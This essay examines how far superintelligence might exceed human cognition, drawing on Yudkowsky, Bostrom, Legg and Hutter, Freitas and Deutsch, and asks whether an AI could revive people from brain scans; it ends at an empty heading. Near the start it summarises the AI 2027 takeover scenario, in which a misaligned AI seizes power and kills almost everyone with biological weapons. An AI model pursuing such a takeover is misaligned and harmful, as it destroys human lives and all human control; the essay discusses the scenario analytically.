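# How far superintelligence could exceed human minds, and whether it could model and revive people

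## The two claims and the terms they use

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds human ability, including that of large groups of experts, across nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet, so much of the writing about it consists of forecasts and scenarios. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. One of its two endings is a takeover, in which misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers didn't intend) gain effectively all power over what humanity controls. In this ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and robots then scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival".

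That phrase makes sense only if two claims hold. The first is that Consensus-1 is so far beyond people that they cannot stop it. In the story, one of the AIs that later design Consensus-1 is already far beyond the top human geniuses in every field by 2028. The second is that a stored scan contains enough of a person for some later machine to bring that person back. A scan could contain much less than that and still be worth studying.

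The scale-gap claim is that the human range, the spread of ability from the least to the most capable people, is small compared with the range of possible intelligence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the claim plainly, saying that physics permits geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. The claim is about distances on a scale, not when AI will cover them or how much practical power each further step would bring.

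The revival claim is that a superintelligence could bring back people after death, or humanity after extinction. It concerns ability and doesn't predict that the system would do so. A person can accept either claim without the other. Minds far better than ours may be possible even if the information that made up a dead person is gone. And if a well-preserved brain holds everything that matters about a person, human engineers might eventually revive that person without a superintelligence.

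### How human thought is limited

The economist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of why human reasoning falls short of an ideal. Economic theory in his day assumed a decision-maker who could put a value on every possible outcome, rank them all, and calculate which action led to the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted to replace this decision-maker with one whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. This idea is now called bounded rationality, which means decision-making by a mind with limited time, memory, information and computing power.

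Simon's chooser looks for an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take an offer that reaches it, without working out the best price any buyer would pay. Simon also studied two chess positions from the middle of a game, and estimated that the next eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By searching only for clearly won positions, and then for replies that might spoil them, he had fewer than 100 lines to examine. So a bounded mind can still play decent chess. Researchers dispute whether the errors that such shortcuts cause are true defects.

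Researchers have estimated some of the bounds. Working memory, which keeps items in mind while a person uses them, holds only a few at a time. George Miller estimated about seven, and Nelson Cowan later proposed about four chunks. A chunk is a meaningful group, so 911 007 101 123 counts as four items rather than twelve. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives both estimates and adds that the number varies with the material, from around eight digits and close to six concrete words down to only one or two shaded cubes. In an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently rehearsing lists of words, and participants then recalled about three chunks, however long the list was.

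A second number, more contentious, is the speed at which people turn information into action. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put it at about 10 bits per second. Their typist shows how they count. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, and about one bit of information per character (English is very predictable), that makes

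2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove each second. When someone types, how hard a finger strikes the key does not count, because it doesn't change the text. The senses gather about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times this rate.

The figure of ten bits per second is approximate, and the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski contest it. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising an object at a glance. The figure also leaves out activities such as dancing and dreaming, for which nobody knows how to separate signal from noise. Even so, the human mind is slow compared with a home internet connection, which carries tens of millions of bits per second.

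Neurons are also slow. They fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a personal computer performs some 10 billion elementary operations in the same time, the neurobiologist Liqun Luo writes in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018). The brain makes up much of this ten-million-fold gap by working in parallel. It has about 100 billion neurons, each with roughly a thousand inputs and as many outputs, which is how a tennis player can return a 160-mile-an-hour serve within a few hundred milliseconds. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement allows a thousand sequential transistor steps for every neural spike, an assumption meant to favor the brain, and still arrives at machine thought 10,000 times faster than a person's. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a reason for caution about such estimates. On the A100, a chip widely used for AI, reading from even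 the nearest cache takes about 30 clock ticks and reading from the next one takes 200 or more, so the clock rate overstates how quickly the chip does useful work. Comparing neurons with transistors shows that faster thought is physically possible, but it does not give the speed of any real system.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, notes that the computer he was writing on needed 80, and that the brain uses 20% of the body's energy while making up 2% of its weight. The brain is superbly efficient, but its power supply is small and nearly fixed, and a person can't add a second brain to work on a hard problem.

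People also have little time to learn. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to limits of time, computation and communication. Everything a person learns must come from well under a million hours of experience. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a person talking without pause at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say as much. Zheng and Meister similarly calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits every second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

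People can pass on what they have learned only at a limited rate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews studies that found speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Digital systems can copy the results of learning directly from one machine to another. Griffiths explains teaching, writing, the division of labour and scientific journals as ways people make up for being unable to do this. These methods work well enough that a fair comparison between humans and machines has to include them.

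### What counts as superintelligence

Beating the cleverest individual would therefore be a weak test. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to finish at least about ten times sooner. It must do this on virtually every kind of task that interests people. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fail the test because each does only one thing. Millions of copies of an AI working side by side can count as a single superintelligence.

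The experts in this comparison have only the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. The cutoff matters because experts with later tools could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, and then no machine could ever meet the standard. Genewein and colleagues set a much lower standard for ordinary artificial general intelligence (AGI), which only has to roughly match the median person on most cognitive tasks.

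These working definitions draw on a formal scale that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It measures an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI, which real machines can only approximate, sits at the top of the scale and gives the scale-gap claim the upper end it needs. But nobody can calculate a person's score. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, also criticize the weighting because they see no serious foundation for treating simple environments as more likely than complex ones. They distinguish "superhuman" from "superintelligent", which many writers treat as the same. A superhuman machine does better than people at a given problem, while a superintelligent one solves it.

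*AI 2027* uses a more familiar unit, the gap in AI research ability between a typical scientist at the story's leading company and the best human genius. It places a single copy of the system Agent-5 two of these gaps above that genius. If the scale-gap claim is right, that is still quite close to human ability, and in the story the system improves a good deal further over the following months.

None of these definitions includes the ability to revive the dead, so the revival claim needs its own evidence. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list uploading human brains among the feats that nobody can be sure it would achieve.

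### Models of people, and what it would mean to revive them

A machine could "model" a person in several senses, and success in one of them may say little about the others.

- A behavioural model predicts what a person says or does without copying how the brain produces it. A program that has read ten years of someone's emails and drafts the next reply is a crude example.
- A whole brain emulation, or upload, is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's working from its scanned structure. The scans in *AI 2027* would be the raw material for one.
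- A reconstruction is a version of a person built from indirect evidence such as writings, recordings and DNA, without the brain.

The last of these describes where the evidence comes from, not what happens inside the finished reconstruction. A reconstruction might be only a behavioural model, such as a chatbot that sounds like someone's late grandmother. Good predictions would not show that it is more than that, because a program could forecast a man's votes and purchases for years without containing anything that corresponds to his memory of his wedding.

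"Reviving humanity" is just as loose. It can mean bringing back the same individuals who died. It can mean making new people who share their characters, their languages and perhaps some of their memories. Or it can mean restoring the species, so that there are living humans again, whoever they are.

The memory bank at the end of *AI 2027* holds both brain scans and genomes. A scan might help to bring back an individual. A genome contains none of what its owner learned or remembered, so at most it could yield something like an identical twin born later. A large collection of genomes might be enough to restart the species without reviving anyone who had died. The story also includes bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like rooms and approve of everything the AI does. Creating them would count as reviving humanity only under a very loose definition.

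Restoring the species is the least demanding of these projects because it requires no information about particular people, although someone would still have to raise the first children. Bringing back the same individuals is the hardest because it requires detailed information about each person and an answer to the philosophical question of what makes a later person the same as an earlier one.

### Where AI stands, and where opinions divide

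Dominitz and Manski recall that Simon, who had described the limits of human reason, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was much too early, but by December 2026 AI systems have done things that would have seemed far-fetched even two years before. Genewein and colleagues list several of these achievements. AI has proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids under an outside force, can break down in finite time. It has proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It has also translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches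 for them. In the report's judgement, current models already exceed people in many respects but are not yet general enough to count even as AGI.

The revival claim has no comparable record. Nobody has emulated a human brain, let alone brought back a person who died.

People who accept the two claims and people who doubt them disagree about the following questions:

1. Does the scale of possible intelligence run far beyond the best human minds, or are those minds already general enough to understand whatever a machine could?
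2. How wide is the human range in practice, judged by the time AI has taken to pass from the weakest to the strongest people at a task?
3. What does extra intelligence achieve when the obstacle is missing data, slow experiments or plain chance?
4. How well can anyone, or anything, predict what a particular person will do?
5. What does a preserved or scanned brain retain, and is it enough to bring its owner back?
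6. Could records stand in for a lost brain, and would the result be the same person?
7. Would a misaligned superintelligence have any reason to keep people's scans, or to use them?
8. Do the flaws of human thinking count for or against either claim?

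## The case that human minds fill a small part of a long scale

### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known statement of the claim that human minds fill a small part of a long scale is a diagram. Yudkowsky often drew it in his lectures and published it in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. It shows a line that starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein side by side. All four sit near the left-hand end, and the rest of the line is empty. Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top because people deal socially only with other humans.

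Yudkowsky put the two people so close together because their brains share a design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them make only small adjustments to that design. Their brains differ far more from a chimpanzee's than from each other. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), an introduction for newcomers, makes a similar argument from evolutionary time. It says the step from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees took about fifty million years and major redesigns of several brain structures, while the step from chimpanzees to humans took about five million years and minor changes. The step from the average human to Einstein took no evolution, only the ordinary variation between people. The text suggests a scale on which Einstein scores 100, the average human 98, the village idiot 90, chimpanzees 60, rats 30 and flatworms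 10.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky had reserved the right-hand side for things like a Jupiter Brain, a planet-sized computer. He admits that his examples come from science fiction and that generalising from fiction is a fallacy, but he thinks the habit of imagining such minds is useful.

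Part of this disagreement arises because the diagram doesn't specify what its scale measures. Einstein belongs beside the village idiot if it measures how much brains differ in design, but on a scale of ability in theoretical physics, the village idiot belongs beside the chimpanzee, since neither would ever have discovered general relativity. Yudkowsky means differences in design, but the anatomy all humans share is weaker evidence for his placement than it seems. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of common parts can't by itself show that two people are close together and the mouse is far away.

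### What similar brains can show

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) rejects a further conclusion that some people draw from the diagram. They argue that because the smartest and slowest humans have almost the same brain, the step between them must be easy to engineer, so AI will cross the whole human range very quickly. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car at home might reason that, since the fast and slow cars are so similar, a home-made car that reaches two miles an hour will soon match the fast ones. But a rocket car that crawls because of a broken fuel tank needs about an afternoon of tinkering, while the home-made car might need two centuries of engineering.

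People may differ as the rocket cars do, with the cleverest being better copies of a design that everyone shares. Harmful mutations would produce this pattern. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people carry more of them than others. If these mutations affect thinking, people will vary in intelligence even if the design itself is very hard to improve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part won't make it better. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed dead brains long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living ones.

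This is a good reply to the claim that the human range must be easy to cross. The similarity of human brains says little about how hard each level of intelligence is to build. (How quickly AI has in fact crossed the range is a separate, historical question, on which Yudkowsky gave some ground in 2025.)

AI Impacts also argues, mostly from evidence about performance, that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year's Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

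These ratios are hard to translate into distances between minds, because someone who is slightly better at each of several steps in a research project can finish with many times the output. AI Impacts is unsure how much of the spread comes from general ability, from learning, or from skills that have little to do with thinking. It also leaves aside how far possible intelligence extends above people, so the dispute over the village idiot's place doesn't settle the more important half of the scale-gap claim. Human abilities may vary widely and still all be far below what is possible.

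### Why humans may be near the minimum

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Yudkowsky's comparison in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom also gives a reason to expect a lot of room above humans. He writes that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and filled this role because they got there first (Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*).

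The argument behind that sentence has several steps:

1. A species needs some minimum of intelligence before it can start a technological civilisation.
2. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, over hundreds of thousands or millions of years.
3. A species that has reached the minimum can build up knowledge through teaching and writing, which works much faster than genetic change.
4. The first species to reach the minimum will therefore have its civilisation before evolution can carry it far beyond that point.
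5. Humans were the first on Earth to do this, so they are probably not far above the minimum.

Evolution has had little time to adapt the human brain to mathematics or engineering. People began to farm about 12,000 years ago. If the human line took five million years to develop from chimpanzee-like ancestors, everything from the first farms to the first computers falls within the last 0.25% of that time. According to Yudkowsky, evolution instead adapted people to hunt deer and then argue for a larger share of the meat. He compares Einstein's success in using such a brain for physics to building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello.

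The argument that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation has two weaknesses. First, *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and people with much the same brains as ours lived for most of that time without farming. Perhaps knowledge accumulated slowly at first, but perhaps farming required a stable climate or a large enough population, in which case humans could have been well past the intellectual minimum for a long time. The second and more basic weakness is that the argument gives no information about how much intelligence is possible. It removes a reason for thinking that people are near the top, but a species could be the least intelligent one able to build a civilisation and still have only a little room above it.

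Bostrom's argument also depends on intelligence bringing power. In a short essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) writes that humanity owes its dominance to its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that Bostrom attributes humanity's huge gain in power to a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity, but ignores the much larger increase that came before humans and had no such effect. Both facts would make sense if civilisation requires a minimum level of intelligence, because brain growth would then bring little power until a small increase crossed that level. But if power arrives in jumps, it is harder to predict what intelligence beyond ours would bring. A mind somewhat above ours might gain very little power until it reached another threshold, and nobody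 knows whether there is one.

### What a digital mind could have that a brain cannot

The argument for a high ceiling relies more on what computers can do. In their Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds:

- They can take in and produce information very quickly. A current language model can read several books in seconds. A person who reads 238 words a minute needs more than six hours for one book of 90,000 words.
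- They can think faster when they have more computing power, either by speeding up one line of thought or by following many at once.
- They can hold far more in working memory than a person's handful of chunks, and current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps while running, and so exchange old hardware for faster or more efficient hardware.
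- Their operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause them, restore them from a backup or start thousands more.
- They can share experience directly. Identical copies can even pool the small adjustments that each makes as it learns, so that one copy's lesson reaches all the others.

People vary in some of these respects, such as how fast they read or how long a list they can remember. But no person has any of the last three, and in the others the whole human range is small compared with what current machines can do.

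Speed is the easiest advantage to put into numbers. Suppose a machine thinks exactly as a person does, but a million times faster. A year contains about 31,557,600 seconds, so the time it needs for a year of thought is

31,557,600 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 32 seconds.

At a million times human speed, a century of thought would take about 53 minutes. At the more modest factor of 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement arrives at, a year of thought would take that long. Someone talking at 150 words a minute produces a word every 0.4 seconds, which would feel like more than four days to a machine running a million times faster than a human. Laboratory experiments would seem similarly slow.

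Speed alone gives more thought of the same kind, so a chimpanzee sped up a million times would still not prove theorems. But a person's reasoning, sped up and copied, would already far exceed what any individual can do. Yudkowsky makes a similar point. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone who did nothing else while awake could have 5,760 of them a month, and nobody comes close to that.

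All six advantages grow as computing power does. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at this rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people on Earth. This estimate extrapolates from the past decade, and the growth in spending in particular may not last.

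Digital minds may have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues mention that analog computation, which works with continuous quantities instead of ones and zeros, could in principle use less energy. They also discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, that people think in deep abstractions because they communicate so slowly. On this view, a mind that can exchange only a little information at a time must build good internal models of the world and of other people, which a machine that communicates much faster might never need to do. Training on human writing seems to give AI at least some of these abstractions anyway, but it isn't clear whether that is enough.

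Brundage reports a different doubt from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Bengio sees good mathematical reasons why AI might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, and thinks human intelligence may face the same wall. This could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are larger than ours, are not superintelligent. If so, computers would end up about as smart as people, with quicker access to much more knowledge. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis in 2015. An AI that proves new results about the Navier–Stokes equations does more than access knowledge quickly, so any wall is probably higher than the hypothesis suggested, though recent results can't rule one out.

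### Two attempts to measure the scale

Yudkowsky's line would be more convincing with numbers on it. Legg and Hutter, who are also among the authors of the DeepMind report, came closest to supplying them. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

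Here π is the agent, anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment, μ, is whatever responds to those actions. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which the definition caps at 1. E contains every environment that has this cap and that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

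K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The result, Υ(π), is the agent's score.

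Scores on this measure depend heavily on breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it excels in one environment and fails to exploit even simple patterns in others. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of the scale, starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler ones more likely. After each observation it adjusts these probabilities. It then considers every way the future might go and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Because it weights environments the same way the score does, no other agent can do better on average, although some may well do better in a particular environment.

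Nobody could run AIXI, even on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. To find an environment's complexity, a machine would have to identify the shortest program that describes it. Some shorter candidates may still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop and give the right answer. Genewein and colleagues add that approximating AIXI by brute force takes very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. The scale may be long, and moving up it may take a great deal of computing power.

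The formula has a maximum score, but no one knows how humans would score on it. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, where they can spot the pattern and use it, but don't know how people would do in more complex ones. Much of the human brain processes information from the senses, and many of the environments the formula covers look nothing like the world those senses evolved for. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

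The weights make the score still harder to use as a measure of distance. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) explains that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on performance in those at or below 100. If people handled the simplest environments nearly as well as AIXI, their score would be close to AIXI's, which is the maximum, even if AIXI were far better at everything people find hard.

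The score also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that agents' scores have no such guarantee. If AIXI's first action is to turn left, for example, an unfavorable choice of machine can put nearly all the weight on an environment where turning left permanently ends reward and any other first move brings full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to zero. Other machines can give an agent that does nothing a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

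Leike and Hutter regard these rigged machines as unnatural, but they found no accepted way to pick out a natural one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness chose a simple machine, generated random programs on it and used these as test environments. The results looked sensible and held up under small changes to the machine, though it was the only one they had tried. Their test gives some reassurance that ordinary choices of machine produce reasonable rankings of simple agents, but it doesn't measure how far Einstein is from the top of the scale.

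Robert Freitas, who writes about extraterrestrial life, proposed a scale that does give humans a number. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, defines the sentience quotient as

SQ = log₁₀(I / M),

where I is the rate at which a brain processes information, in bits per second, and M is its mass in kilograms. Each extra point means ten times as much processing per kilogram. A human neuron has a mass of about 10^−10 kilograms and handles at least 1,000 bits per second, so the ratio is 10^13 and the SQ is +13.

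The bottom of Freitas's scale, −70, represents a single neuron with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit. The top, +50, comes from a limit that the physicist Hans Bremermann derived from quantum mechanics. Freitas puts the Venus flytrap at about +1, the Apple II home computer at +5 and the Cray-1 supercomputer at about +9. A mind built from superconducting switches would reach +23, ten points above people. The whole human range takes up a tiny part of this scale, with 37 powers of ten above it.

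But the sentience quotient measures how fast a system processes information per unit of mass, not how intelligent it is. Insects and mammals all score within a few points of humans because they all use neurons, so honeybees and people come out nearly equal. A single superconducting switch scores +23, although it can't think. A larger brain also gets no credit for its size, because the quotient divides by mass. Freitas acknowledges part of this, saying that the quotient gives only a brain's maximum potential and that a badly programmed brain with a high quotient could still be very stupid.

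Even the human figure depends on what one counts. In his earlier book, *Xenology*, Freitas estimates that a 70-kilogram man processes at least 10^12 bits per second, which gives an SQ of about +10 using the mass of the whole body. Using the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour and a brain mass of 1.4 kilograms gives an SQ close to +1, level with the Venus flytrap. The scale shows that physics allows matter to process information vastly more densely than neurons do, but not how much smarter the result would be.

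Both measures compress a mind into one number, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects what it calls the linear model, in which every intelligent being can be placed, at least roughly, on a single line from less to more intelligent. If the paper is right, even a very capable AI will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and those failures alone won't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent IQ test score also won't show that it is good at anything else. The scale-gap claim can survive this criticism if it compares minds across many tasks, because a system could be far ahead of people at nearly all of them even if no single number captured the difference. But the empty stretch to the right of Einstein would then represent many different gaps, some of which could be small.

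## The case that human minds are already general

Yudkowsky's diagram leaves a long empty stretch to the right of Einstein. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes that no higher kind of mind belongs there. He argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can explain anything that has an explanation. A machine might think much faster and remember far more than a person, but in his view it could not have an idea that people could never understand.

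### The jump to universality

Deutsch's argument relies on what he calls the jump to universality, in which a gradually improving system suddenly becomes able to do everything in some domain. Eliason's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity* include Deutsch's example of written numbers. An ancient set of numerals can be extended with a symbol for a larger number, but the new set also has a highest symbol, beyond which people must go back to tallying. The digits 0 to 9 can express every whole number because a digit's value depends on its position. A rival system could be shorter or easier to use, but it could not express any more whole numbers. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump.

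In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (2022), he divides his case into a part about hardware and a part about software. Combined with his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), it goes as follows:

1. A brain is a computer that can run any program, as long as it has enough time and memory.
2. So if a brain's hardware prevents it from thinking something, the brain must be too slow or its memory too small.
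3. Technology can remedy both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. All minds create understanding in the same basic way, by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Deutsch takes this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper.
5. People can already do this, so no explanation is open to a superintelligence and closed to them.

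The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply that this "cannot be so". He argues that people can use computers to overcome limits of speed or memory, just as they have long used pencil and paper. Even if some ideas need a special piece of brain that humans lack, Deutsch told Patel, an artificial device could do the same job by computing which electrical signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. A person born without the part needed for love, if there is one, could then have it added.

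History gives Deutsch some support. Human brains have changed little in tens of thousands of years, yet people have gone from stone tools to quantum theory, so understanding can grow enormously without much change in the brain. Deutsch thinks prehistoric people made so little progress for so long because their cultures suppressed new ideas, not because they lacked brainpower. This explanation is speculative, since nobody knows how prehistoric parents treated inventive children.

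Deutsch's statements about AI have held up less well. In the book he called the results of fifty-eight years of work on thinking machines "nil", and in 2019 he still contrasted real thinking with AI programs that search ever more narrowly for a fixed goal. AI has since proved new results about the Navier–Stokes equations. Either these systems create explanations in his sense, or much discovery doesn't require them. Human thought could be universal in both cases, but in the second, a machine could get far ahead of people without being better at explaining things.

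### What a person "can" think

Someone who says that a person can think anything may have one of three abilities in mind:

- Turing completeness is the ability to carry out any procedure that a computer can, given unlimited time and memory.
- Unlimited-time learning is the ability to understand any idea, and not merely follow the steps, given as long as it takes.
- Lifetime understanding is the ability to do so before dying.

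The evidence that human minds are Turing complete is very good, except that nothing physical has unlimited memory. A patient person with a pencil can follow any program line by line, but may not understand the result. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, a short rule whose values grow so fast that even A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, the commenter could probably work out A(5, 5), which is unimaginably larger, but this has little to do with understanding the answer.

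The theory of computation therefore can't establish Deutsch's conclusion by itself. He also needs Popper's account of how minds create understanding, which is a philosophical view, not a theorem. Someone who accepts everything Deutsch says about computers can still doubt that guessing and criticising will eventually lead a human to every idea.

Even if they would, an idea may take too long to learn. Suppose the shortest proof of some theorem is ten billion words long. Every line might be easy, but for someone who reads 238 words a minute, eight hours a day, the whole proof would take

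10,000,000,000 ÷ (238 × 60 × 8 × 365) ≈ 240 years.

Deutsch could answer that a good explanation would be much shorter than the proof. Often it would be, but some truths may have no short explanation.

Deutsch accepts that speed imposes limits. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 routes. A person checking one route a second would need nearly two billion years, while a computer checking a billion a second would need just under two years. Both can solve the problem in Deutsch's sense, but only the computer could finish within a human lifetime. Each city added multiplies the number of routes by 20 or more, so checking every route soon becomes impractical for computers too, although cleverer methods avoid most of the checking.

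### Replies to Deutsch

A common reply is that an ant's nervous system may also be Turing complete, yet no ant will ever understand physics. If that's right, Turing completeness can't be what sets people apart. Deutsch can accept this because he thinks the important difference is in the software. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. When Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, Deutsch attributed the behavior to a sophisticated program in the cat's genes. He said that animals can do remarkable things in places they have never seen, but they can't tell a story, which takes the same kind of creativity as forming an explanation.

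The comparison with animals raises another problem for Deutsch. A chimpanzee doesn't notice that it lacks quantum theory, and people might not notice if some ideas were beyond them. So the fact that people have never met an idea they couldn't eventually grasp is weak evidence that they can grasp every idea. Humans can ask questions they can't yet answer, which chimpanzees don't seem to do, but they would have no sign of an idea they couldn't even ask about.

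Patel also asked whether every human could explain what the smartest humans can. By his figures, 21% to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said they could, unless they had brain damage. Deutsch thinks the group is too large for defective hardware to be the cause, so the difficulty must be software, which includes what people have learned and what they care about. He compared them with someone he knows who would like to speak Mandarin but will never care enough to learn it.

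Patel countered with identical twins raised in different adoptive families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about the same as when the same people take the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that such twins might share some unidentified trait that leads parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but the trait would have to affect different families in much the same way. A simpler explanation is that genes affect how well a brain learns. The literacy figures are weaker evidence, since people who think perfectly well in another language can also score poorly on a test in English.

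If the ability to understand does rise gradually from the least to the most able people, universality comes in degrees, and a mind could have more of it than Einstein did. But a gradual boundary doesn't prove that there is anything new above it. Children learn to read over several years, and once they can read, there is no higher kind of reading left to learn.

Other critics grant that people and superintelligences would differ only in speed and memory, but say that a large enough difference in quantity has the effects of a difference in kind. A person can hold about four chunks in mind at once. If an idea depends on seeing how forty things affect one another, a person can write down all forty but can still think about only a few at a time. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines building a gigantic computer that simulates a human perfectly, and says that the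 builder still wouldn't understand that human in the usual sense. Gradual additions to the builder's own brain might eventually change this, but the improved builder couldn't explain the result to their earlier self, just as an adult couldn't explain the mathematics of semiconductors to a child in kindergarten.

This is compatible with Deutsch's claim about what people could understand in principle, but it makes that claim much less reassuring. A chess player whose opponent has 10,000 times as long to think is not helped by knowing that both could find the same moves given enough time.

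### Intelligence in many dimensions

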